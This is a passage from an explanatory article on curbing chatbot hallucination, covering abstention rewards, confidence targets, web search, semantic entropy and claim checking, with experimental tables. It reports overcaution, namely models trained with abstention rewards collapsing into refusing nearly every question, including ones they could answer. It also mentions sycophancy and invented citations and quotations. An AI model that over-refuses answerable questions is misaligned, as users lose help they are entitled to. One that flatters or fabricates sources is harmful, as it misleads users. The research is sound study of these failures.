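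(right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all answers

Answering "I don't know" scores above this average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Nearly all of a model's guesses at a birthday it has never read are wrong, so training makes it more likely to say "I don't know" when asked for one. Training has the opposite effect when the model is asked for the capital of France, because most of its answers are right.

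The researchers trained two models on one set of factual questions, then tested them on new questions from that set and on three other sets. They did this once with the models answering from memory and once with retrieved documents added to each question. The table gives averages over the four sets. The models abstained on most of the remaining questions.

| Model and reward | Wrong, from memory | Right, from memory | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents |
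|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama, abstention counts as wrong | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, abstention earns 0 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 61.4% | 22.7% | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, abstention counts as wrong | 70.6% | 28.6% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen, abstention earns 0 | 12.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 37.6% |

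When Llama answered from memory, training with the new reward lowered its share of wrong answers by 33 points and its share of right answers by one point, compared with the untrained model. A fairer comparison is with the same training under the old reward, because that shows what the model could have learned instead. By that measure, Llama gave about a sixth fewer right answers and Qwen about a third fewer. The new reward may still be worth using, since both models avoided far more wrong answers than they lost right ones.

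An older method did much worse than Wei and colleagues' reward on questions outside the subject used for training. It fine-tunes the model on a set of questions and answers, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model got the question wrong in all of 256 attempts. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama on school mathematics problems after this fine-tuning, it abstained on 91% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83% before. The model trained with their reward got 85% right and abstained on 3%.

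### How abstention training goes wrong

When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for declining to answer from 0 to 0.5, Llama's wrong answers on one question set fell by another 3.6 points, but its right answers fell by 6.1 points.

Smaller models can stop answering altogether when they are rewarded for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for abstaining cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. It then abstained on 41% of the questions and got about 49% right. The same reward made a 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstain on every question, although it could get about half of them right. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 led to 99.9% refusals in models that search before answering.

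*KARL* traces this collapse to the start of training, when a model still gets many questions wrong. At that stage, most of the groups of responses that teach it about abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best in them. The model soon abstains so often that it rarely produces the right answers that would have taught it to abstain less.

A reward can also have too little effect, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. In the medical experiment, the models said "I don't know" too rarely on open-ended questions for the reward to make much difference.

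A different approach is to make the model more helpful when it declines to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards the model for declining an unanswerable question and for explaining well what is wrong or missing. This would help with a question about General Fenwright, because a user who learns that no such general appears in the records can check the name.

### One model for different levels of caution

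A fixed penalty for errors builds one level of caution into a model, but a librarian and a quiz player need different levels. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target in the question, which would let each user choose the level. Earlier attempts to train a model this way failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target was.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found the cause in a routine step of reward training. After subtracting the group's average from each reward, the software divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions:

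| Confidence target | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Wrong answer after adjustment | Abstention after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 | +1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the division cancels this difference in groups with only one or two kinds of outcome, so training on those groups affects the model the same way at both targets. Most groups are of this kind. Only a group with all three outcomes (right, wrong and abstention) can preserve some of the difference.

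He and colleagues left out the division. The large penalties at high targets could then have dominated the training, so the researchers gradually scaled them down. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. When told to answer everything, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right.

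The model still missed the 90% target on average, and it did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the accuracy of its answers fell an average of 38 points short of the target, and a larger model fell 37 points short. The reward trains a model to act on its confidence, but for rare facts, such as details about minor generals, the confidence itself is often wrong.

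### OpenAI's comparison

Commercial developers rarely publish experiments that change only a model's reward for declining to answer. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points lower. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong: it was right 46% of the time when it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The figures Kalai and colleagues later published in Nature show the same pattern. The comparison shows that a commercial model can avoid most of its errors on such questions while giving nearly as many right answers. The two models differ in many ways, though,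 so it doesn't establish that abstention training caused the improvement.

### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval can add facts by putting passages from documents or the web into the text that the model continues, whereas abstention training adds none. If a passage gives a general's date of death, the model becomes likely to give that date even if it never learned it.

A web search can also help when it finds nothing. The empty result becomes part of the text the chatbot continues, and "I found no record of him" follows from it more naturally than a date does. This is probably why Jung and Gonen saw chatbots with web search decline to answer questions about invented names more often.

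But a model can still ignore weak evidence. In Wei and colleagues' table, giving the untrained Llama documents increased its share of correct answers but did not reduce its share of wrong ones. Its abstention rate fell from about 15% to 8%, so the documents seem to have made it more likely to answer. Its errors fell to 19% only when it was also trained with the new reward.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested how search affects hallucination in two commercial models. They held three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it, even if the claim was true. Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%.

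The results for research questions show which errors search removed.

| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search mostly got rid of invented references, but half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond their sources. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find a real paper and then make up what it contained. Fan and colleagues think GPT-5.2 did worse partly because it cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedias.

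Search didn't reduce errors on every subject. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions was 34% without search and 36% with it. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a chatbot's first reply came back in later replies in the same conversation.

### When the search finds the wrong thing

Search works least well on rare subjects, where models need it most. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers and about obscure real ones. The models declined to answer more often when the items were invented and had more trouble with the obscure real ones, which had presumably appeared a few times in their training data. A web search may have the same problem. It finds nothing about an invented general, but it may find two sentences about a minor real one and a whole page about someone else with the same name.

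The sources can also be wrong. In December 2024, Google's AI Overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* and gave its release date as that August, which had already passed. The programmer Simon Willison traced the plot and the date to a wiki where fans write about films they would like to see. Some readers objected that the model had faithfully summarised what it was given, and Willison agreed that the fault lay in the larger system, but the summary could still mislead users into expecting a film.

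A follow-up question sometimes helps. Willison describes an example from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims. Google's AI Mode usually rejected a common piece of misinformation but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield then asked it for the evidence for and against a picture being a real photograph of a woman named Shirley Slade. The reply started out neutral but concluded that the photograph was fake.

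Text invented by AI is a more awkward problem because it may appear in normally reliable sources. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. Until the correction, a chatbot that searched for the remark could have found it in a respected newspaper. A search for the EFF's imaginary staff members could also turn up the articles that quoted them. None of these trials measured how often search returns such text.

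### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing may give a different answer when asked the same question again. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, uses such differences to look for hallucinations without any outside source. Semantic entropy, also from 2023, compares the meanings of the answers rather than their wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* developed this method further in 2024.

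Suppose someone asks a chatbot five times how General Fenwright died, and gets these replies:

1. He was shot at Gettysburg.
2. A bullet killed him during the Battle of Gettysburg.
3. He died of typhoid.
4. Typhoid fever killed him in camp.
5. He drowned while crossing a river.

Another model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Ignoring small details such as the camp, this gives three groups, with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is

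−(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05

Semantic entropy measures how much a chatbot's answers to the same question differ in meaning. For five answers, it is 0 if they all agree and 1.61 if they all differ. A developer sets a limit, and the software flags or withholds answers above it. If a chatbot phrases the same true answer about a famous general in five ways, the semantic entropy is 0 because all five mean the same thing. A method that compared only the wording would count them as five different answers.

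*HalluScan* (2026) notes that methods based on repeated answers work with any model and need no extra training, but take a lot of computing. Generating five answers takes roughly five times as much computing as generating one. Comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for five answers and 45 for ten. *HEDGE* (2025) tries to avoid this growth by comparing numerical summaries of the answers. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that a high uncertainty score also doesn't reveal the cause of the uncertainty. For example, five different answers to "Name one of Wellington's battles" could all be right.

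### Why a repeated invention escapes

If all five replies had said that Fenwright was shot at Gettysburg, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as for a well-known fact. The method measures how much a model's answers vary, and a model can repeat an invention as consistently as a fact. This is likely when the question strongly suggests one answer. ChatGPT repeatedly named "Levon Honkers" as Rax King's husband, so repeating the question would have made him look more real. A low temperature makes such repetition even more likely.

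*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most likely answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations came out identical ten times in a row. Semantic entropy would also miss inventions that kept their meaning but changed their wording, so the total share it misses is probably larger.

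The remedy proposed in the same work is to fine-tune the model on varied answers so that its guesses vary more when it is uncertain. Another is to ask different models the same question, since they are less likely to invent the same husband. But models trained on similar text can make the same association, as when both Gemini and ChatGPT connected Setsuko's diary with the battle of Saipan.

Training can also weaken the signal that these methods depend on. Wei and colleagues took the majority answer from many samples of the original Llama 3.1 8B, and found that taking more samples reduced hallucinations and increased abstentions. After ordinary fine-tuning, or reward training that counted abstentions as wrong, the model hardly ever abstained, no matter how many samples they took.

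### Checking each claim

A biography of General Fenwright may contain a dozen claims, so comparing whole biographies would be clumsy. Checkers instead split a finished answer into single claims and look for evidence on each.

Fan and colleagues built such a checker to grade the conversations in their test. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and decides whether to search again, up to five times. The program can open whole web pages and PDF files. It then checks separately whether the cited source exists and whether that source supports the claim.

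Reading the full text matters because a search result shows only a few lines. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the table shows how often each checker agreed with them.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
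| An older checker that reads only search extracts | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The students took about ten hours to check ten answers. The program's searches for the same answers cost only about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the language model, but the program disagreed with the students on about one in eight decisions about content. If the students were right, it would misjudge one or two claims, on average, in an answer with 12.

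A checker that doesn't search costs less to run but is much weaker on facts. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find false passages and correct them in one step. It correctly decided whether a text contained a hallucination in 89% of their test cases, half of which contained none. But the test covered many kinds of error, such as contradicting a supplied document, and the model often missed plain factual errors because it lacked the background knowledge. For example, it could hardly catch a false date of death for an obscure general if it had never learned the right one.

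Claim checkers cannot easily detect what an answer leaves out. Willison makes this point about deep research tools, which write long reports from many online sources. A reader can catch most inventions by following the references, but nothing in the report shows when the search missed an important source.

### Tracing an answer to a record

The best way to check a chatbot's claim about archive material is to consult the record itself. If a chatbot cites a letter by General Fenwright in a particular box, someone can look up the box in the archive's catalogue, open it and read the letter. Finding the catalogue entry shows only that the source exists. The letter may be real but its contents may be nothing like the chatbot's description, which was the more common error in Fan and colleagues' test.

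Mark Humphries checked GPT-6.2 Astra's identification of the Canadian sketchbook artist against archival sources, which supported it. When a lead is false, the search can take days and still prove nothing, as the calculation about books and letters showed. A chatbot produces a citation in seconds, so relying on such checks shifts most of the work to librarians and archivists.

People also skip easy checks. A lawyer can look up a court decision by its official reference in minutes. Yet a public database of legal decisions about invented material in court filings grew from 116 cases in late May 2025 to 168 by early July, according to Willison. In one American case, a trial judge issued an order that relied on fake cases, and an appeal court stopped it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that people without a lawyer account for most of the American cases. They are also the least able to pay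 someone to check.

### Using the check as a reward

A developer can run the check during training instead of after every answer, so users don't have to wait for it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does this with a reward based on retrieved documents. On PopQA questions about little-known subjects, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Its accuracy across all the questions fell by less than 15% of its earlier value, because it mostly declined to answer questions it would have got wrong.

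*Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to ancient Chinese history. A program extracts the people, places, dates and relationships from an answer and compares them with an expert-verified reference. Matches raise the reward, and missing or distorted items lower it. After this training, the historical accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51 to 58 out of 100 when GPT-4o rated the answers, and from 68 to 80 when Gemini 2.5 did.

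The two judges' scores for the same model differ by about 20 points, so only the direction of the change means much. The method also needs an expert reference for every training question. Preparing 3,000 samples was feasible for a well-documented tradition with official dynastic histories, but nobody can write a reference for every obscure general. The trial did not test whether the model learned to reject invented generals.

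### Which remedy for which cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | Rewards that favour guessing | Rare facts about which the model is wrongly confident | Some right answers |
| Web search | Facts missing from the training text | Bad sources, and details the source doesn't contain | Time and computing |
| Repeated questions | None, but it detects unstable guesses | Inventions that stay the same | Several answers for each question |
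| Claim checking | None, but it catches errors after writing | Omissions, and claims with no accessible record | Searches for every claim, or human time |

Abstention training and search complement each other, because search supplies facts and training teaches the model to decline to answer when it lacks them. In Wei and colleagues' trial, the combination cut Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 19% and raised its right answers from 32% to 44%, which neither did alone. None of these trials combined all four remedies.

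Commercial products use several of these methods, but the companies seldom disclose how much each contributes. The AA-Omniscience test comes closest to showing the effect of training, because the models answer from memory. Artificial Analysis now gives the best model a net score of 67, up from just above 0 in November 2025, although the test has since become harder. Caution still reduces correct answers as well as errors. Gemini 4 Argon makes fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2 but also gets fewer answers right.

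Of the things chatbots invent, references seem to be disappearing fastest. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, but that models have become more inclined to agree with the user. If this includes agreeing with false premises, a chatbot that no longer invents books may still accept an invented battle that the user mentions.
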